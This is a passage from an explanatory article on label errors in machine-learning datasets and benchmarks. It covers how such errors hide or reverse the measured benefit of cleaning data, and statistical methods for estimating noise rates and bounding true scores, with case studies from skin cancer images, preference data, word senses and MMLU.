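Cleaning the training data raises the true score by 4 points but lowers the recorded score by 3.8. A team that saw only the recorded scores would keep the worse model. Removing the mislabeled test items makes the two models look equal, because they differ only on those items, so the team has to correct the test labels to see the benefit.

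The earlier formula for the gap between two models gives the same result. It depends on m − u, the share of mislabeled items on which a model matches the wrong label minus the share it answers correctly. Cleaning the training labels lowers m − u from 0.70 to −0.86. When 5% of the test labels are wrong, this shifts the gap by −7.8 points, so the recorded gain is 4.0 − 7.8 = −3.8 points. To break even on the original key, the retrained model would have to get 380 more of the correctly labeled items right.

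This can't happen with purely random errors, because they have no pattern that a model could learn in training and apply to new test items. In that case, errors in the test labels only shrink the measured benefit of cleaning the training labels.

### Skin cancer images with two sets of labels

In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) ran all four experiments. They used 804 images of melanomas and moles, each with a biopsy result and the majority opinion of, on average, about 21 dermatologists. The majority opinion disagreed with the biopsy on 277 images (34%).

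The researchers trained the same type of network on each set of labels and tested it on 384 of the images. They never tested a network on an image it had trained on. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Tested against dermatologists' labels | Tested against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

If the biopsies are right, training on better labels raised the true score by 9.6 points, but when the models are scored against the dermatologists' labels, the same change appears to have lowered the score by 10.5 points.

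With only two classes, every wrong answer on a mislabeled image matches the wrong label, so these averages are enough to work out where the networks differed. The dermatologists were wrong on 134 of the 384 test images. The network trained on their labels repeated about 65% of those mistakes, and the one trained on biopsies repeated about 37%. On the images that the dermatologists got right, both networks were correct about 80% of the time. Nearly all of the difference between the networks therefore comes from the mislabeled images, as in the worked example. The 37% also shows that some images mislead both doctors and networks, even a network that has never seen the doctors' labels.

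These images were unusually hard because every lesion had needed a biopsy. A cleaned dataset would have far fewer label errors. If the networks behaved the same way with 2% of labels wrong, the true gain and the apparent loss would both shrink to about 0.6 points. The study also tested only one network design on a small set of images.

### Cleaning that seems to achieve nothing

Shared errors can also hide a benefit without reversing it. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) studied a model that predicts which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. The dataset labels an app "removed" if it disappeared from the store between two dates, although some developers withdraw their own apps. It labels every other app "stable", including spam that nobody has caught yet.

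The researchers ran three detection methods on 870,514 apps and removed the flagged apps from the training data. This never improved the model's score, and the score fell further as more apps were removed. They point out that the test labels come from the same process as the training labels and contain the same errors, so any benefit of cleaning would not show up in the test score.

That explanation is plausible, but the flagged apps may also have been correctly labeled and merely unusual. A model trained only on the apps that all three methods flagged ranked test apps far worse than chance, so the labels in that group run opposite to the usual pattern. But two of the methods flag apps whose labels contradict that pattern, so this would happen even if the labels were right. Malware scanners provide better evidence. Among removed apps that two scanners independently classified as malicious,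 flagged apps were less than half as common as expected, which suggests some of the flags were right. The scanner results provided no such support for flags on stable apps.

Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, built a dataset with known true values, which let them measure the benefit of cleaning the training data. The dataset imitates materials data that programs extract from published papers, with mistakes such as misread digits and confused units. On materials left out of training, cleaning the training data reduced the model's true prediction error by 22%, from 0.175 to 0.136. Errors in the test data hid this benefit, and the researchers recommend cleaning the test set first.

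### Preference labels in HH-RLHF

The preference audit by Song and colleagues compared four training sets by training one model on each. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had confirmed about 3,900 errors among the 160,490 usable training pairs. The first set kept the original labels, the second left out nearly all of the confirmed errors, and the third reversed 2,890 labels and dropped 974 pairs. The fourth left out 8,344 pairs that the researchers' automatic filter had flagged, and did not use the judge's verdicts.

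The scores below give the share of test pairs on which the model favors the reply labeled as preferred. The test errors are the 191 described earlier.

| Test labels | Pairs | Original training set | Errors removed | Errors repaired | All flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,535 | 68.45% | 68.76% | 68.96% | 68.79% |
| Errors removed | 8,344 | 69.19% | 69.53% | 69.76% | 69.67% |
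| Errors repaired | 8,486 | 69.18% | 69.57% | 69.77% | 69.71% |
| Reversed pairs only | 142 | 69.01% | 71.83% | 70.42% | 72.54% |
| Reversed pairs, at least two judges | 97 | 76.29% | 75.26% | 77.32% | 79.38% |

Repairing the training labels raised the score by 0.51 points on the original test labels and 0.59 on the repaired ones, so the test errors reduced the measured benefit only slightly. This is partly because confirmed errors make up only 2.2% of the test, and partly because the model had not learned them. After training on the original labels, it favored the corrected reply on 69% of the reversed pairs, about the same as its accuracy on the whole test. The figure was 65% before training, so even the uncleaned data moved the model away from these wrong labels, probably because the many correctly labeled conversations outweighed the mistakes.

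The audit could not easily have found the kind of error that caused the reversal in the skin cancer study. Its filter flags labels that conflict with those of similar conversations or that a language model rates as implausible. If annotators consistently made the same mistake, their labels would agree with one another, and the filter could miss many of these errors.

The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. An extra run on the repaired labels, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original key, only 0.10 points above the uncleaned result. A better-controlled experiment continued training from one shared checkpoint, with five runs on the original labels and five on the repaired labels. On the 142 reversed pairs, every run with repaired labels beat every run with original labels, by 3.6 points on average. Across the whole repaired test,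 the average gain was 0.15 points. The labels differed only during the last fifth of training, which may have limited the gain.

The number of test errors found depends heavily on the judge. The researchers gave the 448 pairs of conversations in the test audit to two more judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found an error in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Three judges who decided independently at those rates would all agree about a third of the time by chance, so the 48% agreement reported earlier is fairly weak.

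| Judges who must confirm an error | Confirmed errors | Share of test set | How often three other models reject the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 191 | 2.2% | 73–83% |
| At least two of the three | 118 | 1.4% | 79–91% |
| All three | 38 | 0.4% | 87–95% |

The last column suggests that the stricter lists contain clearer errors. But the models also rejected the label on 53% to 61% of the flagged items that Gemini had cleared, compared with 35% to 39% across the whole test. Gemini may have missed some errors among these items, or the items may be harder. Song and colleagues add that the judges and the tested models may agree partly because they share biases.

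### Word senses: correcting the test labels

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied the training and test sets for a much older task, in which a program chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In "The study focuses on a microbe", for example, "study" could mean an investigation or the report that describes it.

The standard test had already been corrected once, in 2022. Philippov and colleagues had eight versions of GPT-5.5 answer its 4,917 questions and selected those where the answers of at least six versions differed from the label. They used these questions and the answers of a panel of other systems to compile a list of 363 items for three professional lexicographers. An item stayed in the test only if at least two lexicographers agreed on a sense. The lexicographers changed 211 labels, and the researchers dropped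 56 items, about half because at least two lexicographers found no usable answer and the rest because all three chose differently. The resulting test, lexEN, has 4,861 items.

The researchers then scored the same saved answers against all three keys.

| System | Original key | 2022 corrections | lexEN | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
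| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +9.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |

The last four are specialized systems trained on labeled examples. SANDWiCH ranks first on the original key but falls about ten points behind the frontier models on lexEN. The label corrections described earlier produced a much smaller reversal on ImageNet.

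The specialized systems gain less from corrections to the answer key, partly because they share more of its mistakes. The last round of corrections turned 177 of Claude Fable 5's answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. For ConSeC, the figures were 113 and 79, so it had matched far more of the labels that were replaced. SANDWiCH lost more correct answers than it gained, as would be expected if it had learned the mistakes. The same result could also occur if its training data had included some of the test labels.

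### Word senses: correcting the training labels

ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM are trained on SemCor, a collection of texts in which people marked the senses of 226,036 words. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of these words for $866. Its labels differed from the human ones for 21.3% of them. They then retrained the three systems on the new labels, keeping the same designs and settings. In the table below, all three are trained on SemCor alone, whereas the version of ConSeC in the previous table had extra training data.

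| System | Original test labels | 2022 corrections | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% | 78.9% → 86.8% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% | 81.3% → 88.1% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% | 83.3% → 90.7% |

Retraining helped even on the original test labels, by 2.4 to 3.4 points, and the gain grew with each round of corrections. Philippov and colleagues attribute the growth to the cleaner answer keys, which no longer count the retrained systems' correct answers as errors. Some of the growth after the first column probably occurred because the 2022 version of the test dropped words with only one possible sense, which leave no room for improvement.

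The dictionary lists each word's most common sense first, and SemCor's annotators seem to have chosen that sense too often. They gave it to 73.7% of the words, while GPT-5.5 gave it to 68.1%. On the two older tests, the retrained systems improved by about 12 to 18 points on words whose labeled sense is not the first one, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on words labeled with the first sense. The systems may now choose the first sense too rarely, or it may also appear too often in the test labels, in which case part of the apparent loss comes from errors in those labels.

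No expert checked the new SemCor labels, so the 21.3% is not an error rate. The retraining results show that the changes helped on balance, but many individual changes could still be wrong.

### When the same model corrects the labels and takes the test

A model that relabels both the training and test sets can put its own mistakes into both. If it consistently gets 3% of the labels wrong, a smaller model trained on its labels can score up to 3 points too high. The relabeling model's own score could be too high by the same amount.

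The lexEN column above has this problem because GPT-5.5 relabeled the training data and also helped choose which test labels people would review. Philippov and colleagues therefore base their conclusion about retraining on the two older sets of test labels, which people wrote without help from these models. They also repeated the relabeling with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from a different company. On the original test labels, ConSeC scored 84.1% whether it was trained on Gemma's labels or GPT-5.5's, while BEM scored 79.8% with Gemma's and 81.1% with GPT-5.5's.

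One indirect link between the training and test labels remains. The older test labels are public, so both relabeling models may have seen them in pretraining and carried some of their patterns into SemCor. But GPT-5.5 agrees with only 85.4% of the original test labels, so it can't simply be repeating them.

GPT-5.5 has an advantage on lexEN because a label could change only where most versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed it. The lexicographers didn't know which sense was the old label or which one a model preferred, but the review page highlighted senses that an earlier annotation or the automated systems had marked as plausible, which may have influenced their choices. Claude Fable 5 is a better check because Anthropic released it after the items were selected. It gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on GPT-5.5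 having chosen the items. The difference between the two models' final scores is not statistically significant.

In the preference study, Gemini judged both the training and test splits, so a model trained on its corrections might do well on the repaired test by learning Gemini's preferences. The training set made without a judge serves as a control. Training on it raised the score on the original test labels, which no AI had changed, by 0.34 points, compared with 0.51 for the set that Gemini helped repair. Of the 50 extra pairs that the model trained on repaired labels got right on the repaired test, 48 had labels that Gemini had left alone. Gemini's changes to the test labels can therefore explain little of the overall gain.

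Using several AI models doesn't remove errors they all share. In one lexEN item, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all chose the same sense of "negotiation", and all three lexicographers rejected it. Among the 4,554 items that nobody reviewed, five other model families unanimously disputed only 16 labels. This suggests that few errors remain that those models can detect, but finding the others would require people to check a random sample of the labels the models accept, which neither study did.

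## How can the share of wrong labels be estimated without rechecking everything?

The simplest dependable way to estimate the noise rate is to recheck a random sample of labels. If 300 randomly chosen labels all turn out to be right, the noise rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the checker would have noticed an error. Programs that flag suspicious labels find errors much faster, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of the noise rate because some flags are false and the programs miss many errors. Correcting the estimate requires rechecking a random sample of the unflagged labels.

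### The random audit

Suppose the company with 10,000 animal photographs, 160 of them mislabeled, has an expert recheck 500 at random. The expert will find about eight errors, so the estimated noise rate is 8/500, or 1.6%. A different random sample of 500 might contain four errors or thirteen, so the estimate needs a confidence interval.

Clopper and Pearson published an exact confidence interval for a proportion in 1934, which recent work such as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) still cites. The upper end of the 95% interval is the noise rate at which an audit would find the observed number of errors or fewer 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would find that number or more 2.5% of the time. For eight errors in 500 checked labels, the interval runs from 0.7% to 3.1%.

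An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, n random checks miss every error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table shows how many checks it takes to establish a given bound with 95% confidence.

| Noise rate is below | Checks needed if no label is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
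|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The auditor has to decide in advance how many labels to check. Stopping only when the figures look good will make the upper bound on the share of wrong labels too low.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 299 are enough for a million labels as well as for 10,000. Small tests are an exception. In a 500-question test, one wrong label is 0.2% of the total, so only a full recheck can show that the rate is below 0.1%.

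An audit can also find no errors even though one class is badly labeled. If the company has 80 photographs labeled "lynx" and every one of them shows a different animal, a random sample of 299 labels will include none of them about 9% of the time. An auditor who cares about individual classes should check some labels from each.

### Checkers who make mistakes

Let s be the share of wrong labels that a checker catches, and f the share of right labels that the checker mistakenly rejects. The audit then reports

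apparent rate = sε + f(1 − ε).

If the true noise rate is 1.6%, a checker who catches 67% of the wrong labels and rejects 2% of the correct ones will report a rate of 3.0%. About two thirds of the reported errors are false alarms, because 98.4% of the labels are correct and the checker can mistakenly reject any of them.

If s and f are known, solving for ε corrects the estimate:

ε = (apparent rate − f) / (s − f).

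When label errors are rare, a small mistake in f can change the corrected rate a lot. If the auditor estimated f at 3% instead of 2%, the corrected rate in this example would fall from 1.6% to almost zero. It is therefore usually better to have a second person confirm each reported error than to correct for false alarms afterwards.

Confirmation does not correct for missed errors. If a checker catches only a share s of errors, the upper bound on the noise rate after a clean audit of n labels rises from 3/n to about 3/(sn). At s = 67%, 299 clean checks show only that the noise rate is below 1.5%. Checkers can miss far more errors on hard material. The 2024 reviewers of FrontierMath put its error rate at about 5%, but Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of the problems. If 42% is a fair guide to the true error rate, the reviewers caught only about one error in eight.

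One way to measure s is to plant some known errors in the audit and count how many the checker finds. Another is to have two people check the same labels separately. Suppose one finds eight errors and the other finds nine, with six in common. The second person caught six of the first person's eight, or 75%. If that is also the share of all errors that the second person caught, there are 9/0.75 = 12 errors in total. In general,

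estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

This assumes that the two people miss errors independently. In practice, both tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimated total too low. With several checkers, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 uses the checkers' votes to estimate which labels are wrong, uses those estimates to estimate how often each checker errs, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. In its basic form, this method also assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently.

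### Confident learning

At a noise rate of 1.6%, a random audit takes about 60 checks to find each error. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find errors faster, using a model trained on the noisy labels. Northcutt and colleagues used this method to find label errors in ten well-known datasets.

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, 400 labeled "wolf" and 600 labeled "husky". The method first divides them into, say, four parts. It trains a model on three parts and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeats this until every photograph has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on a photograph might have memorized its wrong label.

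Next, the method sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class on photographs with that label. Suppose the average is 0.80 for "wolf" and 0.85 for "husky". A photograph counts as a confident wolf if its wolf probability is at least 0.80, and as a confident husky if its husky probability is at least 0.85. If a photograph passed more than one threshold, it would count only for its most probable class.

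| Recorded label | Confident wolves | Confident huskies | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 240 | 10 | 150 | 400 |
| Husky | 30 | 370 | 200 | 600 |

Using a separate threshold for each class corrects for a model that favors one class. If the model gives every photograph a high husky probability, the husky threshold rises too. In this example, a photograph labeled "wolf" with a husky probability of 0.82 isn't counted as an error, even though "husky" is its most probable class according to the model.

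The method must still divide the 350 photographs in the "neither" column between the two species. It assumes that they split in the same proportions as the confident ones, so it multiplies the first row by 400/250 and the second by 600/400.

| Recorded label | Estimated wolves | Estimated huskies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Husky | 45 | 555 | 600 |

The estimated noise rate is (16 + 45)/1,000, or 6.1%. The table also shows that the errors are uneven, with about 10% of the estimated wolves labeled "husky" but only 3% of the estimated huskies labeled "wolf".

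The method scores each photograph by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. A photograph labeled "husky" with a probability of 0.05 for husky and 0.95 for another class scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. The method flags the 61 photographs with the lowest scores, with the most suspicious first.

The same counting works for any number of classes. MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* gives a three-class example in which 56 images labeled "fox" and 32 labeled "cow" have a high probability of showing a dog. On ImageNet, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

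They also prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The chance of an error must depend only on the true class, and each recorded label must be more likely for its own class than for any other. The model's predictions may be inaccurate, but each must fall on the same side of the threshold as an ideal prediction. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox", the ideal dog probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8. The method finds the error unless the model underestimates the probability by more than 0.1.

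Real data break these conditions. Blurry photographs are more likely to be mislabeled and are also harder for the model to classify. And if most wolves in snow are labeled "husky", the model learns that mistake and flags the few correct labels as errors.

### Why flags undercount

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that are flagged. Checking only the flagged labels measures precision but not recall.

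Online workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags across the ten datasets. That share ranged from 15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 90% for the sound clips of AudioSet, so the raw number of flags can be several times too high as an estimate of wrong labels. Some false flags are unusual but correctly labeled examples, such as a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a cockpit.

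Northcutt and colleagues checked ImageNet for label errors that had not been flagged. Experts examined one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, along with one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds per label, compared with five seconds for the online workers. At least two experts judged each image, and they settled disagreements together.

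The experts found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. A flagged image was therefore 2.6 times as likely to have a problem, but the unflagged images are so numerous that they contain most of the errors. If w is the share of items with a flag, the estimate for the whole dataset is

ε = w × (error rate among flagged items) + (1 − w) × (error rate among unflagged items).

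The method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, so w is 10.9% and the estimate is 4.5% + 14.3% = 18.8%. The researchers put the figure closer to 20% because they added the 14% to the nearly 6% that the online workers had confirmed. By either estimate, the method flagged only about a quarter of the problems.

Much of the 18.8% comes from pictures that show two objects, where the recorded label fits one and the model's suggestion fits the other. A stricter definition of a wrong label lowers every figure.

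| What counts as an error | Flagged images | Unflagged images | All images | Recall of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem with the label | 41.4% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 24% |
| The recorded label doesn't fit the picture | 28.3% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 33% |
| It doesn't fit, and the model's suggestion does | 17.7% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 40% |

The middle row matches the definition of noise used here, so ImageNet's noise rate is probably about 9%. That is roughly half the headline figure, but higher than the rate the online workers confirmed by checking only flagged examples.

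### How to divide the checks

The estimate from two samples has a 95% margin of error of approximately

1.96 √[w²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + (1 − w)²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates found among flagged and unflagged items, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers checked. For the 18.8% on ImageNet, the margin is 2.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from the unflagged images.

A simple random sample of the same size, 1,934 images, would have had a margin of error of only 1.7 points. Splitting the checks almost evenly between flagged and unflagged images let the researchers compare the two groups, but checking fewer flagged images and more unflagged ones would have given a more precise estimate of the overall rate.

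Better flags make the combined approach more efficient. Suppose a program flags 200 of the company's 10,000 photographs and 120 of those are mislabeled, which leaves 40 errors among the other 9,800. If the expert checks all 200 flagged photographs and a random 500 of the rest, the margin of error is about 0.5 percentage points. A plain random audit would need about 2,000 checks for the same margin, and it would find only about 32 errors to correct, compared with the 120 found among the flagged photographs.

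The unflagged sample is essential even when it is small. If the expert checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged photographs and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged labels are wrong. The next section explains how to use these samples to correct a model's score.

### Flags from many models' answers

Confident learning needs a model that gives a probability for each class. For a public benchmark, the answers that dozens of models have already given are another source of evidence. Strong models match the answer key more often than weak ones on a sound question, so the key is suspect when weak models match it more often.

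*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* turns this idea into a score. Item response theory is a set of methods for analyzing exams, and the version used here gives the chance that a model matches the key as

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of matching the key changes with ability. That chance is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. For a sound question, d should be close to 1.

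The procedure first estimates the models' abilities from questions that behave normally. It then fits each question twice, once with d fixed at 1, which makes the curve rise with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, which makes it fall. If the falling curve fits the answers better, the procedure flags the question. It doesn't usually flag a hard question with a correct key, because the few models that solve it tend to be the strongest.

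*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied this to 114 models' answers to 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks. The falling curve fitted better for 874 questions. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. With these figures, the two-sample formula gives a total share of about 6.6% for such questions, and the flags caught a little over half of them.

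The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4, rather than people, decided which labels were wrong, after weighing the judgments of several strong models. The indicator flags questions on which strong models disagree with the key, so it would agree with GPT-5.4 even where the strong models were all wrong. A much simpler rule, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

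In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model's total score fairly summarizes its ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. They therefore use three related signals for each question: its average correlation with each of the other questions, the strength of those correlations compared with what chance would produce, and its correlation with the total score. A negative value on any of these makes the question suspect.

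Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier recheck had identified 88 invalid questions among 997. The three signals were better at finding these invalid questions than simpler measures of disagreement, but none found all of them, and each found fewer further down the list.

A sound question can also produce a negative correlation. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when a test measures more than one ability. For example, if a benchmark tests two unrelated skills, a question on the rarer skill may correlate negatively with the total score. Their signals also flag grading faults as well as wrong keys, so a reviewer has to read some of the models' answers to identify the cause.

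### When every model rejects the key

The simplest flag of this kind marks a question if all models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this flag that Yue and Vance published on 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The flag marked 69 of them.

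The researchers could settle 63 of these 69 cases, and the answer key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option and the other had a different right answer. One of the 69 questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. The key's answer is that both fall. All twelve models answered that only net exports fall, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

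If all six unsettled keys turned out to be right, the precision would still be 91%. The recall is much lower, at 40%. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the models unanimously rejected only 34 of them, leaving the other 51 errors unflagged.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. If the earlier reviewers had examined all 5,406 questions, the two-checker formula gives 85 × 63/34, or about 158 wrong keys (2.9% of the questions). The two searches together found 114. The real total is probably higher than 158, since obvious mistakes are easier for both experts and models to notice. The estimate also leaves out unclear questions that have no correct key.

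A weaker requirement catches more errors but also flags more hard questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high school exam with 25 such questions and none in two other exams. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to other questions the models could not see. In the medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. The other 42 may simply have been hard.

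### Shared mistakes

Unanimous dissent is strong evidence on MMLU because most of its questions are now easy for leading models. On a harder test, the models may all make the same mistake. Let u be the chance that the models unanimously reject a wrong key, and v the chance that they unanimously reject a right one. Then

precision = εu / [εu + (1 − ε)v].

With a noise rate of 3%, a u of 40% and a v of 0.1%, precision is about 92%, close to the worst case for MMLU. If v rises to 5%, precision falls to 20%, even though the models reject wrong keys just as often.

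Such a v is quite possible. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question it tested. On three standard tests, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a test of expert knowledge, the candidates agreed on 29% of the questions and were wrong on 79% of those, so unanimous answers contradicted the key on about 23% of all questions in the test. Some answers in the key may be wrong, but it is hard to believe that enough of them are wrong to explain all these disagreements.

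Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured this tendency in three models that answer questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers across questions. Wrong keys would produce some of this agreement, but so would shared training data and images that mislead every model in the same way.

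On 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same and differed from the key. The 95% interval for this share is 7.6% to 10.5%. It accounts for uncertainty from sampling the questions but not for false flags, where the key is actually correct, so it isn't an interval for the noise rate. The researchers call the 134 questions candidates and leave human reviewers to decide whether each key is wrong.

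A small programming choice can also hide most of the flags. When a model's answer was unreadable, an earlier version of the researchers' software replaced it with the answer from the key, so the model appeared to agree with the key. After they fixed this, there were eleven times as many unanimous conflicts.

Asking the models again can help to sort the flags. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that models shown retrieved evidence against their answer abandoned 14% to 27% of their wrong unanimous answers but only 3% to 6% of their right ones. An answer the models keep is therefore slightly more credible, although they kept most of their wrong answers too.

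### Errors that flatter a model

Flagging labels that models disagree with misses any wrong label that the models match. An audit that checks only a model's failures, such as OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, has the same limit. If a model matches a share m of the wrong labels, an audit of its failures can find at most a share 1 − m of them.

That share can be large. In the skin cancer study, the network trained on dermatologists' labels repeated about 65% of their 134 mistakes in the test set. A reviewer who checked only that network's apparent errors would have seen about 47 of the 134. The review would have corrected mostly labels that lowered the network's score and left uncorrected nearly all the wrong labels that raised it.

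Leakage has the same effect, because a model that has memorized a wrong key gives answers that match it. In the item-response audit, one model that scores chatbot replies matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, so a review of its failures would have missed that share of the errors. Similar models matched 38%. Using models from several companies helps if only one of the models was trained on the key, but not if all of them were trained on a public website that contains the answers.

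The only way to measure what these audits miss is to check some of the questions that the models appear to get right. The medical audit included 60 such questions, and Claude rejected none of the keys. However, finding no errors in 60 checks is compatible with a noise rate of up to 5%. At that rate, the roughly 2,500 unaudited questions would contain about 120 wrong keys, nearly as many as the audit found. Ruling out a rate above 1% would have required 299 checks with no errors found, and a checker less likely to share the models' mistakes.

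## How can a benchmark score be corrected or bounded when its labels are imperfect?

The most dependable way to correct a score is to recheck a random sample of labels and count how often the model's answers switch between correct and incorrect. A formula can correct the score from the noise rate alone, but the result is badly wrong if the model makes the same mistakes as the labelers. Without any assumption about those mistakes, one can still bound the true score.

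For example, a model might score 90% on 10,000 four-option questions. If experts recheck 400 randomly chosen labels and find 20 wrong, the estimated noise rate is 5%.

| Method | What it assumes | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | At most 5% of labels are wrong | 85% to 95% |
| Worst-case bound, allowing for uncertainty in the noise rate | At most 7.6% of labels are wrong | 82.4% to 97.6% |
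| Formula | Label errors are independent of the model's errors | 94.6% (92.8% to 97.3%) |
| Audited sample | The experts' verdicts are right | 94.5% (92.4% to 96.6%) |

### The worst case

The first row applies the earlier limit that wrong labels can't move a score by more than the noise rate.

Economists call this approach partial identification, because the data rule out some values but do not determine a single one. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), Horowitz and Manski proved that the same limits hold for any proportion measured with errors, and that they cannot be narrowed without further information. *Econometrica* published a later version in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*.

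The bound requires an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, not just an estimate of 5%. Finding 20 errors in 400 labels is compatible with a noise rate from 3.1% to 7.6%, so a safer range for the true score uses 7.6% and runs from 82.4% to 97.6%. If the score is meant to describe performance on new questions of the same kind, sampling error widens the range by about 0.6 points at each end.

Horowitz and Manski also give a narrower range for errors that are independent of the true values. They call such data "contaminated" and data without this guarantee "corrupted". With an observed share r and an upper limit λ on the error rate, the range for contaminated data is

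(r − λ) / (1 − λ) to r / (1 − λ),

or 89.5% to 94.7% in the example. The model's true score is then the same on the 9,500 correctly labeled questions as on the whole test, and it earned between 8,500 and 9,000 marks on them.

For answer keys, the range is narrower still, from 94.4% to 94.7%. A correct answer never matches a wrong label, so a model that is right about 94% of the time can match at most about 6% of the wrong labels. Nearly all the uncertainty in the worst-case bound therefore comes from not knowing whether the model shares the labelers' mistakes.

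Checking part of the data can also narrow the bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, describes extensions of the bounds to partly verified data. Suppose experts recheck all 1,000 questions the model was marked wrong on and find that it was right on 475. If at most 500 labels are wrong in total, no more than 25 wrong labels remain among the answers marked right, and the true score is between 94.5% and 94.75%. If the limit is 760 wrong labels (7.6%), the lower bound falls to 91.9%.

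Horowitz and Manski argue that reporting bounds is more natural than reporting a single estimate that the data can't support. This is sound advice for a claim about one model's ability, but bounds 15 points wide don't help choose between two models whose scores are 3 points apart.

### Inverting the score formula

If label errors are independent of the model's errors, the earlier formula for the recorded score can be solved for the true score:

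a = (r − εq) / (1 − ε(1 + q)).

Here q is the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label. With four options and evenly spread errors, q is 1/3, so the true score is 0.8833/0.9333, or 94.6%. With two options, q is 1 and the true score is 94.4%.

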